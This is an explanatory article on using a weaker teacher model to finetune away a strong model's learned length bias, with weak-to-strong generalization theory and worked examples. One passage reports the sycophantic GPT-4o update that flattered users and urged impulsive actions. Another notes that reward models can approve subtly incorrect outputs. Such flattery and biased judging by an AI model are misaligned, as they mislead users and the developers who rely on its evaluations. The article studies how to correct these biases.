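# Removing a model's learned biases with a weaker teacher, and checking the removal without labels

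## A strong model with a learned bias and a weaker teacher without it

A model's learned bias is a consistent tendency, acquired in training, to favour answers with some feature more than their correctness warrants. Language models acquire many such biases. In one much-studied case, a model comparing two answers may favour the longer one whether or not it is better. One possible remedy is to train the model further on the judgments of a weaker model, or of a person, who makes more mistakes than the model but doesn't share the bias. Whether this can work depends on what kinds of mistakes the model and its teacher each make.

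### One judge that prefers length and one that does not

Suppose a language model reads two solutions to the same problem and picks the better one. A model in this role is called a judge, and developers now use judges for much of their evaluation. Suppose also that the longer solution is better in exactly half of the pairs, and that the two halves are equally hard. The table gives invented figures for two judges, a student and a weak teacher. The student is the strong model whose bias developers want to remove. The weak teacher is a less accurate model or person whose choices will train the student.

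| | Student | Weak teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the longer solution is better | 96% | 70% |
| Right when the shorter solution is better | 72% | 70% |
| Right overall | 84% | 70% |
| Picks the longer solution | 62% | 50% |

The last row follows from the first two. The student picks the longer solution in 96% of the pairs in the first half, where the longer one is right, and in 28% of those in the second, where it is wrong, which averages to 62%. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, defines length bias as accuracy where the longer answer is right minus accuracy where the shorter one is. By this definition, the student's bias is 24 percentage points and the teacher's is zero. But the teacher is less accurate in both halves, though by only two points in the second, so replacing the student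 with it would lower accuracy. The aim is to remove the student's bias while keeping its overall accuracy, for instance with a judge that is right in 84% of both kinds of pair.

Over 1,000 pairs, the student makes 160 mistakes, and in 140 of them it picks the longer solution when the shorter is better. The teacher makes 300 mistakes, 150 in each direction. Errors like the teacher's, which don't consistently favor one direction, are label noise and average out. Over 10,000 pairs, the teacher's share of longer picks will almost always be within about a percentage point of 50%. The student's share will be just as stable, but at 62%, and adding more pairs won't change that.

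An overall accuracy figure can hide this bias. If the longer solution were better in 80% of the test pairs, the student would score 91% despite its trouble with the other 20%. Zou and colleagues found this problem in an existing benchmark, where judges had a related bias towards the more informative answer. That answer was wrong in only 32% of the pairs, and the judges scored above 65%. When the researchers rebalanced the pairs so that the more informative answer was wrong in half of them, accuracy fell to around 55%, slightly better than guessing.

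Measuring any of these accuracies requires trusted labels, which are answers verified independently of both student and teacher, such as by running a program or checking a proof. The teacher supplies only weak labels, which may be wrong. Human ratings are not automatically trusted labels either. Zou and colleagues use human preferences as their standard and assume the annotators are unbiased, which would be false if the annotators shared the judge's bias toward longer answers.

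### Finetuning on the teacher's labels

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. For a judge, that is "first" or "second". Training adjusts the parameters using labelled examples. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the label, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would make the label more probable, and moves every parameter a small step in that direction. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text, where the label is the next piece of the text. Finetuning starts from the pretrained parameters and continues on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. In the length example, these are pairs of solutions labelled with the teacher's choices. The program cannot distinguish right labels from wrong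 ones, so it trains the student to prefer the worse solution on the 30% of pairs that the teacher labels wrongly. If the student became an exact copy of the teacher, it would lose its length bias, but its accuracy would also fall by 14 points.

Developers also finetune models with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, which is typically a language model modified to output a single number instead of text and trained to predict which responses people prefer.

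### Where learned biases come from

Much of length bias comes from human preference data, which developers collect by having raters compare responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which reviews the published evidence, cites Singhal and colleagues for the finding that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones, and Eisenstein and colleagues for the finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplifies even a slight skew like this. Some of the skew is legitimate, because a longer answer is often more complete. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that this is the likely origin of the bias, and gives similar explanations for biases toward bulleted lists, jargon and flattery. Each feature may accompany the responses that annotators preferred, and a model can then treat it as a stand-in for quality. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature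 and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general.

However, the feature that researchers name may not be the one that matters most. When Zou and colleagues made the answers equal in length, GPT-4o's bias towards the more informative answer fell from 59.0 points to 44.6 on one benchmark, so most of the bias remained without any difference in length.

A model can also learn biases from its raters' habits. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) research agenda, lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error in human judgments. It assumes the model has more expertise on the task than its raters. Reward models can then pass these errors on to the models they train. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* warns that a reward model trained on flawed judgments can learn to routinely approve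 subtly incorrect outputs.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for length bias on grade-school mathematics. For each problem they prepared a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not it is padded. Both versions answer the same problems, so differences in difficulty can't explain a gap between the two rates. All five models showed a gap. An older one, built on the DeBERTa language model, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but ranked it above the incorrect one at a high rate when it was padded. Several newer ones gave padded answers lower scores, sometimes low enough that a wrong answer ranked above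 a correct but wordy one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias.

Whether the judges of 2026 favor long or short answers evidently depends on the model and the test. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five of the 2026 language models they tested were biased against the better answer when it was the padded one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on the benchmark MT-Bench, but cautions against generalizing from a single rubric. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured length bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values mean a preference for longer answers, and found +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro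 and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures deserve little weight, because they rest on 50 pairs and Soumik elsewhere in the paper describes all the models as preferring the shorter answer. The arithmetic of the example is the same for a judge that underrates long answers, with the two halves exchanged.

### A bias that passed its checks

A well-documented case of a learned bias towards agreeableness in a deployed model is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered its users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.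 One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting this tendency.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it launched the model because of the users' response. That response was poor evidence about sycophancy, because user approval was one of the likely sources of the bias.

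A later case shows that a learned bias can spread beyond the setting where it was trained. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in its audit, that reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same problem without them. The reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, but as mentions rose there, they rose by nearly the same proportion outside it. Testing only under the Nerdy setting would therefore have missed the spread.

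### The weak-to-strong setting

Research on finetuning a strong model with a weaker one's labels took its present form with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and the OpenAI researchers studied this problem in advance by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They finetuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then finetuned a larger model on those weak labels. They also finetuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for comparison. The larger student models consistently became more accurate than the teachers that supplied their labels, an effect the researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. They had reason to hope for this result because a strong pretrained model should already represent the task well, so the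 teacher only has to draw out that ability.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy after weak labels − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy after correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

It is 0 when the student does no better than its teacher and 1 when it reaches the ceiling.

The usual question in this research is whether a student can exceed its teacher. In the length example, the student is already more accurate than the teacher before any finetuning, at 84% to 70%, but it has a bias that the teacher lacks. The usual measure doesn't show whether training removes that bias. It is the share of the gap that the student recovers between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy it would reach with trusted labels. Suppose that training on trusted labels would bring the student to 90%. If training on weak labels leaves it right in 84% of both kinds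 of pair, it has recovered (84 − 70) ÷ (90 − 70), or 70%, of the gap. It has also recovered 70% if it still has its original accuracies of 96% on one kind and 72% on the other.

Burns and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the weak teacher made the systematic errors. These errors came from the teacher's lack of capability, depended on the example, and were harder to deal with than uniform noise. A teacher whose errors are random with respect to length is therefore a favourable case. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) criticises the literature for generally assuming clean data, when in practice both the teacher and the examples it labels often have systematic biases.

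AISI's *Learning Theory* treats as open questions when methods of this family really work and how large the remaining errors are. In the length example, the first question is under what conditions finetuning on the teacher's labels shrinks the 24-point gap to zero, and how much of the student's accuracy survives. The second is how anyone could tell whether a gap remains. Burns and colleagues scored their students against correct labels, but they note that no such labels will exist for tasks that people cannot evaluate. Without them, the 96% and 72% accuracies can't be measured. An observer can still see that the student picks the longer solution in 62% of pairs, but a flawless judge would do the same on a set where the longer solution was better 62% of the time.

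## Why noisy labels can correct a biased model

Training moves a student towards the average of the labels on inputs that it treats alike. Label noise cancels in an average, so a teacher less accurate than the student can still correct the student's bias. But finetuning can stop well before the student reaches that average, which leaves part of its original bias in place.

### What an average keeps

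Suppose the student must give a single number c for some input, and the weak labels y for that input vary around an average m. Under squared loss, the penalty for each label is (y − c)², and its average splits into two parts:

average of (y − c)² = variance of y + (m − c)²

The student cannot affect the variance, so its best choice is c = m. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models, is also minimized at c = m. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, use the general form of this result, which holds for a family of losses called Bregman divergences.

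If a teacher marks solutions out of ten, and its marks are too high as often as they are too low and by the same amounts, then its average mark for a solution, m, is correct even when individual marks vary widely. If the teacher also adds a point to every long solution, m is one point too high for those solutions, and collecting more labels won't correct this error.

In the length example the labels are choices, so the average is a probability. Let p be the probability that the first solution is better, given everything the student can detect in the pair, and let r be the rate at which the teacher names the wrong solution. The label is "first" either because the first solution is better and the teacher is right, or because the second is better and the teacher is wrong:

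(1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = (1 − 2r)p + r

With r = 0.3, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.38. Every value moves towards one half, but none crosses it as long as r is below one half. A student that learned these averages exactly and always picked the more probable solution would therefore make the same choices as one trained on correct labels. The student's accuracy is limited by how much it can detect, not by the teacher's 70% accuracy.

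*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) extends the formula to any number of answers K, with wrong labels spread evenly over the wrong answers. The order of the answers stays the same as long as the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, which is 75% for four answers. The error rate can also differ between inputs, so a teacher that is worse on difficult problems still preserves the order if its errors on each input are spread evenly.

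A teacher with unequal error rates can give the student a new bias. Suppose the teacher wrongly picks the shorter solution in 20% of the pairs where the longer is better, and wrongly picks the longer in 40% of the others. Its labels still carry information because the two rates sum to less than one, the standard condition that *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) gives for learning from such labels. But the average label reaches one half when the longer solution has only a 25% chance of being better, so the student would learn to favour length. Someone who knew both rates could correct this by moving the threshold. Without them, the right decision rule is usually not identifiable, meaning that more than one rule fits the data and the stated assumptions. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves this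 for most classification problems and gives a method for one exception, two-answer problems in which both answers are right equally often. The length example belongs to this exception only because the longer solution is better in exactly half of its pairs.

A weak teacher model usually gives the same label every time it sees the same pair, so asking it again adds nothing. The averaging happens across different pairs, when the student applies what it learned from one to another. This adds a condition that the algebra leaves implicit. The teacher's mistakes must follow no pattern the student can represent, because the student can learn such a pattern and the mistakes then won't cancel.

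### The price of a 70% teacher

The factor 1 − 2r measures how much of the signal is left. For a teacher with 70% accuracy, r is 0.3 and the factor is 0.4. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) derives the same factor for the covariance between the noisy labels and a classifier's answers. It writes the factor as 1 − e₊ − e₋, where e₊ and e₋ are the error rates of the labels on positive and negative examples.

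Suppose a developer wants to know how often the longer solution is better within some group of pairs, with a standard error of one percentage point. If the true rate is 50%, this takes 2,500 correct labels. With the weak teacher, the developer observes the shrunken rate and has to divide by 0.4 to recover the true one, which also magnifies the sampling error. The observed rate must therefore be accurate to 0.4 points, which takes 15,625 labels, or 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many. The ratio is larger when the true rate is far from 50%, because correct labels then vary little while noisy labels still vary a lot. At a true rate of 90%, the developer needs about 15.6 times as many labels from the weak teacher.

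The number of labels needed rises steeply as the teacher's accuracy approaches chance. When the true rate is around 50%, a teacher with 60% accuracy needs 25 times as many labels as a perfect one, and a teacher with 51% accuracy needs 2,500 times as many. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a simplified linear model in which the teacher's accuracy falls towards chance as the problem grows. They prove that the student's accuracy still approaches 100% if there are enough weak labels, but stays at chance if there are too few. The student could copy the teacher perfectly but doesn't, because its features emphasise the true pattern more strongly than the teacher's features do.

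A weak signal can also slow training. Xu and colleagues multiplied the distance of probability labels from one half by a factor α, which plays the same role as 1 − 2r in the flip formula. The accuracy of students trained with ordinary cross-entropy dropped rapidly as α fell. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the label and the prediction in the loss, kept high accuracy even at α = 0.001. This remedy suits a teacher that reports probabilities, but helps less when the teacher gives only its choices.

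### How much of the starting bias survives

A student that starts finetuning with a length bias has to travel from its old weights to the ones that fit the teacher's average labels. A simple model shows how far it gets. Let the student's score for a pair be a sum of features, each multiplied by a weight. For one feature, call the starting weight w₀ and the weight that best fits the teacher's average labels w̄. Finetuning then minimises

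½ s(w − w̄)² + ½ λ(w − w₀)²

Here s is the average square of the feature over the finetuning data, so it measures how much the data exercise that feature. The number λ sets the penalty for leaving the starting weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w − w̄ = λ/(λ + s) × (w₀ − w̄)

If the teacher has no length bias and the longer solution is not better on average, w̄ is zero for length, and a fraction λ/(λ + s) of the original length weight remains. With several features, the formula applies to each one separately if they are uncorrelated in the data. If they are correlated, it applies to uncorrelated combinations of them instead.

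Some training methods include such a penalty explicitly, but plain gradient descent has a similar effect without one. With step size h, each step moves the weight by −hs(w − w̄), which multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − hs. After t steps, the fraction of the original distance left is (1 − hs) to the power t. In both formulas, a bias remains where the finetuning data rarely exercise it.

In a numerical example, the student has two features. The first is its evidence about which solution is better, scaled to have an average square of 1. The second is +1 if the first solution is clearly longer, −1 if it is clearly shorter, and 0 if the lengths are about equal. The student starts with the correct weight of 0.8 on evidence and an unwarranted weight of 0.4 on length. Its teacher is right 70% of the time and has no length bias, and λ is 0.1. The table compares finetuning on pairs that all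 differ in length with finetuning on a set in which only 2% do.

| | Before finetuning | All pairs differ in length (s = 1) | 2% differ (s = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of length weight left | 100% | 9% | 83% |
| Weight on length | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Weight on evidence | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Evidence needed before the shorter solution wins | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The last row, the length weight divided by the evidence weight, determines the student's choices. This ratio falls to a fifth of its starting value in the middle column and nearly doubles in the right-hand column. There, an unbiased teacher has made the student's choices more biased, because its noisy labels shrink the evidence weight towards 0.4 of the correct value while the length weight barely moves. A developer who knew the teacher's error rate could undo the shrinkage by multiplying the labels by 2.5, but measuring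 that rate takes trusted labels. With this correction, the evidence weight would stay at 0.8 and the ratio would be 0.42, a small improvement on its starting value.

Gradient descent gives much the same contrast. With a step size of 0.1, after fifty steps, 0.5% of the length weight remains when every pair differs in length, and 90% remains when one pair in fifty does. Halving the weight takes seven steps in the first case and about 350 in the second.

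A developer who matches the two solutions in each pair for length, so that length can't interfere with the comparison, therefore builds a poor dataset for removing a length bias. The useful pairs differ clearly in length, with the longer solution better in half of them. Testing the student on held-out pairs from the matched set would not reveal the remaining bias, since length matters in so few of them. The share of the bias that survives could be smaller or larger than the formula predicts, because a real language model is not linear and finetuning can carry a change from one kind of input to another, as OpenAI's goblins showed.

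Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, analyse a student that starts out biased and a penalty η that holds it near its starting weights. For a teacher with a bias of its own, they prove that the finetuned student's squared error is at least

[1/(1 + η)]² × teacher's squared bias + [η/(1 + η)]² × starting model's squared bias

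plus a term that is never negative. The share η/(1 + η) is the surviving share from above with s = 1. No choice of η removes both biases, since a weaker penalty lets in more of the teacher's and a stronger one preserves more of the student's. If the teacher is merely noisy, training without the penalty gives an unbiased student, but one that makes much less efficient use of its data than a student with correct labels. This agrees with the calculation of 6.25 labels for one.

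*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds a comparable pull in a nonlinear model. Let D be the distance between the student's weights and the correct ones. Near the correct weights, the average pull towards them is at least μD² − φD, where μ depends on the curvature of the loss and φ is an upper limit on how much the teacher's systematic errors can skew the training signal. The pull is guaranteed to point towards the correct weights only while D is greater than φ/μ. Once D falls to φ/μ, the teacher's systematic errors can stop further progress.

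This theorem covers a student that starts with a bias, since bias is one way its weights can differ from the correct ones. But the student must start close to the correct weights. The proof guarantees the pull toward them only up to a maximum angle, which ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on the model's nonlinear function, although in simulations it worked up to about 50 degrees. A student that starts from random weights fails to learn even from correct labels. The researchers also finetuned hundreds of intermediate checkpoints of the language models Pythia and OLMo, and found that students began to surpass their teachers only after enough pretraining.

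### Disagreement with the teacher

The best-known theorem in this field relates a student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its teacher after training. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove it for squared loss:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

All three quantities are average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's final difference from the teacher is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

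The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that training finds the function closest to the teacher's labels within a convex set, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The linear functions of a fixed collection of features form such a set, so this assumption fits a student when only its last layer is finetuned. The second is that the true function belongs to the same set. The teacher can be any function.

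The proof treats the truth, the teacher and the student as three points, with the student at the point of the convex set nearest to the teacher. If the angle at the student were less than 90 degrees, a small move towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher, so the student would not have been the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and by Pythagoras the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. The student thus copies only the part of the teacher's error that its own set of functions can reproduce.

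Charikar and colleagues tested the inequality on simulated data and on predictions of molecular properties, and report that the gain closely followed the disagreement. But on Lipop, a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, all eight students had higher errors than predicted by subtracting the disagreement from the teacher's error. For the best of the eight teachers, the predicted student error was 0.90 and the measured error was 1.07. The calculation still identified the best student, but it uses the teacher's true error, which again requires trusted labels to measure.

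The theorem does not include the student's starting weights. It assumes that training reaches the best fit, and the best fit to an unbiased teacher has no length bias, so the theorem assumes that training has removed the bias. This assumption can fail if finetuning ends early. For example, if the teacher's errors are pure noise with an average square of 0.30, and the student has learned everything correctly except for an unrelated leftover bias with an average square of 0.05, their disagreement is 0.35. The inequality then limits the student's error to at most 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05, which is impossible, and the actual error is 0.05. The leftover bias increases the disagreement and so lowers the limit, even though it makes the student worse. A large disagreement with the teacher is therefore not evidence that a bias has gone.

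A more general version of the theorem covers cases where the truth lies outside the student's set, as happens when a penalty keeps the student's weights near their biased start. It adds an error term proportional to the square root of the distance between the truth and the set. In this example the square root is about 0.22, more than four times the error in question, so the bound is of little use for a bias of this size.

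The theorem also compares the student only with its teacher. In the length example, the student beats its teacher even before finetuning. Somerstep and colleagues argue instead that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the finetuned student beats the same student without finetuning.

Xu and colleagues come closer to covering a biased student. They drop both the convexity assumption and the requirement that the student be able to represent the truth, and they replace these with an explicit correction. For squared loss, the right-hand side of the inequality gains the term

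2 × student's typical error × typical distance between the student and the average teacher

"Typical" means the square root of the average square, averaged over all the teachers that could have produced this student. In the example, if these teachers' errors average out to zero, the student's typical error and its typical distance from the average teacher are both √0.05, so the correction is 0.10. The bound becomes 0.30 − 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.05, which equals the student's error. The result therefore holds for a student that starts biased and stays partly biased. However, it doesn't help detect the remaining bias, because calculating the correction requires knowing the student's own error.

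The correction vanishes when the student matches the average teacher, and Xu and colleagues prove that this happens in a ridge regression example as the student grows much larger than the teacher. That example penalises weights for differing from zero, so the student does not start out biased. Their experiments also suggest that averaging has limited benefits. They split the errors of students trained on Amazon product reviews into a systematic part and a variable part, and the systematic part was much larger. Training on the combined predictions of several teachers lowered the error, mostly by reducing the variable part.

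### Noise that the student can copy

The flip-rate formula treats the teacher's mistakes as random. Whether they are effectively random for the student depends on how much the two models rely on the same features. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of identifying a car's brand, where the teacher uses the car's design and the student uses the logo. The teacher's mistakes about design are almost unrelated to the logo, so for the student they are independent noise and average out.

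Their analysis assigns each model a number of dimensions, which is roughly the number of separate features it uses for the task. Call these d_s for the student and d_w for the teacher, and let d_o be the overlap. The teacher learned from noisy labels, and the noise gave its predictions a certain variance. If the student then trains on N of the teacher's labels, the share of this variance that it inherits is

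[d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)] / d_w

More labels shrink only the second term. Dong and colleagues ran simulations with 100 dimensions for the student and 200 for the teacher. For those dimensions and an overlap of 10, the formula gives an inherited share of 14.5% after 1,000 labels, which approaches 5% as the number of labels grows. With an overlap of 90, the shares are 50.5% and 45% respectively. A teacher that resembles the student is therefore a worse source of labels than an equally accurate one that works differently. When the noise was no larger than the errors due to the models' limited features, the student could fail to beat its teacher.

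If the student has the same features as its teacher, more labels can make it worse. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a linear student and teacher of equal capacity, both trained to convergence without any penalty. With very few labels, the student may learn too little. Once it has as many labels as weights, it reproduces the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. Between these extremes, the shortage of labels can filter out more of the teacher's noise than of its signal, which makes the student better than the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which students also lost their advantage after too many teacher labels. Too many training steps can have a similar effect, as *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) finds for small neural networks with plentiful data.

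None of these models of copied noise includes a student that starts out biased, but we can use the surviving share λ/(λ + s) to work out what would happen to one. Dong and colleagues assume that the finetuning data cover every feature the student uses, and they let the penalty λ shrink to zero. The surviving share then also goes to zero, so a starting bias of any size would vanish in their model. Zeinalpour and Najafi's student does best with fewer labels than weights, which leaves some directions with no data. Their student starts from zero, so it has no bias to keep in those directions. Having few labels protects the student from the teacher's noise, but it would also preserve any length bias the student started with in those directions.

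## Keeping what the strong model knows while its bias is removed

When a biased student disagrees with its weak teacher, either the teacher has made a mistake or the student has followed its bias. Finetuning should change the student's answer only in the second case, but the training program can detect only that the answer differs from the teacher's label, not which one is wrong.

In the length example, suppose the two judges make mistakes independently within each half of the pairs. They then disagree on 364 of 1,000 pairs. The student is right on 252 of these and the teacher on 112. In 98 of those 112, the student picked the longer solution even though it was worse.

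Cross-entropy offers no way to separate the 252 from the 112. Let q be the student's probability that the first solution is better, and let y be the teacher's label, 1 for "first" and 0 for "second". The loss is

CE(q, y) = −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q)

and its slope with respect to the score that the model converts into q is q − y. If the student gives the first solution a probability of 0.95 and the teacher picks the second, the slope is 0.95. It is the same whether the student found an error in the second solution or merely favoured the longer one.

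Knowing which solution is longer helps less than one might expect. The table compares four rules for combining the two judges' choices.

| Rule | Right when longer is better | Right when shorter is better | Right overall | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the student's choice | 96% | 72% | 84% | +24 points |
| Copy the teacher | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Copy the teacher in a random half of the pairs | 83% | 71% | 77% | +12 points |
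| Copy the teacher whenever the student picks the longer solution | 67% | 92% | 79% | −24 points |

The last rule overrides only the suspicious choices, but it lowers accuracy by almost five points and replaces the bias with an equally large one in the opposite direction. When the student picks the longer solution and the teacher disagrees, the student is still right in 144 of 242 cases.

Finetuning can do better than any of these rules because the teacher's mistakes average out over many pairs, while its corrections of the length bias add up. A good method would teach the student the corrections but not the mistakes. The methods below differ in how they try to tell the two apart.

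### What students recovered in the first experiments

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute. These students had no known bias, and neither did any other language model in this section's experiments. The results therefore concern how much of its knowledge a student keeps when trained by a weak teacher. We have to infer what they imply for a biased student from how each method works.

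| Task | Gap recovered by plain finetuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A loss that favours confident predictions |
| Best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Passing the labels through two models of intermediate size |
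| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the responses, without the preferences |

The third task is the closest to the length example, and it had the poorest results.

The gap recovered measures progress from the teacher's accuracy, so it can be positive even when finetuning makes the student worse. If the student in the length example fell from 84% to 77%, it would still have recovered 35% of the gap to a 90% ceiling. In chess, some students with much weaker teachers ended up less accurate than the same model without finetuning. Students trained only on easy puzzles, with correct labels, improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, or slightly worse.

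A student may keep knowledge that doesn't show in its answers. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier to predict the answer from the model's internal activations. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy on the pretrained model and 78% on a model finetuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full finetuning on correct labels. Training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to extract, although the finetuned model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the classifier's. This method again requires trusted labels.

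### Stopping before the student copies its teacher

The simplest safeguard is early stopping, which ends finetuning before the student fully fits the teacher's labels. Early stopping works if training corrects the bias quickly and picks up the teacher's mistakes slowly. This is plausible when most pairs differ clearly in length, but if few do, stopping early leaves the bias in place.

Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its teacher, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best point, which they chose using correct labels, recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap in reward modelling and 15 more in the language tasks than training to the end. Without correct labels, a developer can stop when the student best matches held-out labels from the teacher. In the language tasks, this recovered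 10 points less than stopping at the best point.

Matching the teacher is a poor target because if the teacher is right on 70% of pairs, a perfect student would agree with it on only those pairs. A student that agrees more often has copied some of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found that students agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, although larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

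For length bias, overall agreement gives no information at all in the example. A judge with accuracy a, whose mistakes are independent of the teacher's, agrees with the teacher at a rate of

0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

A student that is right in 84% of pairs therefore agrees with the teacher on 63.6% of them. Both the biased student, which is right in 96% of one kind of pair and 72% of the other, and the desired student, which is right in 84% of each kind, have this agreement rate. A stopping rule based on the agreement rate therefore can't detect whether the bias is gone.

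The right time to stop training also depends on the pattern of the teacher's mistakes, so a time that suits one teacher may be far too late for another. Burns and colleagues made several sets of artificial labels with the same accuracy as a real teacher's. When the wrong labels fell on the longest prompts, students learned the mistakes much faster than they learned a real teacher's. When the wrong labels were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

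The 2026 study of pretraining by Yao and colleagues describes the course of finetuning with a formula. In their simplified model, the student's expected squared distance from the correct weights after T steps is at most

k × D₀ + (1 − k) × D∞

plus a term that vanishes in large models. D₀ is the largest starting distance that the theorem allows, and k is a fraction that shrinks with every step. The final level D∞ is 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ², where δ sets the step size, G measures the noise in single training steps, and μ and φ are the curvature and teacher error from their earlier result. Because D∞ is smaller than D₀, the limit falls throughout training, so the theorem itself gives no reason to stop early.

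The reason comes from their simulations, which set the correlation between the teacher's weights and the correct ones at 0.5 and trained students that started at correlations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for 2,000 steps each. The students that started at 0.7 and 0.9 soon overtook the teacher and levelled off, but then drifted slowly back towards its level. The student that started at 0.1 never overtook it. In a separate test, too large a step size ruined even the students with the best starts. The simulated students began with a known systematic error, because the researchers chose how far their weights pointed away from the correct ones. But the researchers tracked only the total distance from the correct weights, which combines what remains of the original error with any errors newly copied from the teacher.

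The study's experiments with language models do not test early stopping. Yao and colleagues froze each Pythia and OLMo checkpoint and trained only a final linear layer, using a single pass over the weak labels to limit overfitting. A student's success correlated closely with how well a linear classifier could read the right answer from the pretrained model. On a dataset about harmlessness, this explained about 90% of the variation among the Pythia checkpoints. But a model can encode the right answer and still favour longer answers when it chooses.

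A theorem by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, shows why close imitation limits the student:

teacher's error − C√(disagreement) ≤ student's error ≤ teacher's error + C√(disagreement)

Here C is a positive constant, and disagreement is the average divergence between the two models' probabilities. As disagreement approaches zero, the student can't be much better or worse than its teacher. Training minimises this disagreement, so optimising further eventually works against the goal. In the experiments, larger models also tended to be less well calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities matched their accuracy less closely. This is a problem for methods that use the student's confidence as a sign of knowledge.

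### Favouring the student's own predictions

Burns and colleagues' main method of this kind is the confidence loss. It adds a second target, the student's own current answer:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, f_w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability, f_w is the teacher's, and f̂ is the student's probability rounded to 1 or 0. Over the first 20% of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. The rounding cut-off shifts so that exactly half of each batch rounds to 1. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the formula is equivalent to training on a single blended label, (1 − α)f_w + αf̂.

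With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Most of the improvement came from the student copying fewer of the teacher's mistakes. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning. When Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by writing the teacher's answer into every prompt, the loss helped little. The average gap recovered was under 5%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks.

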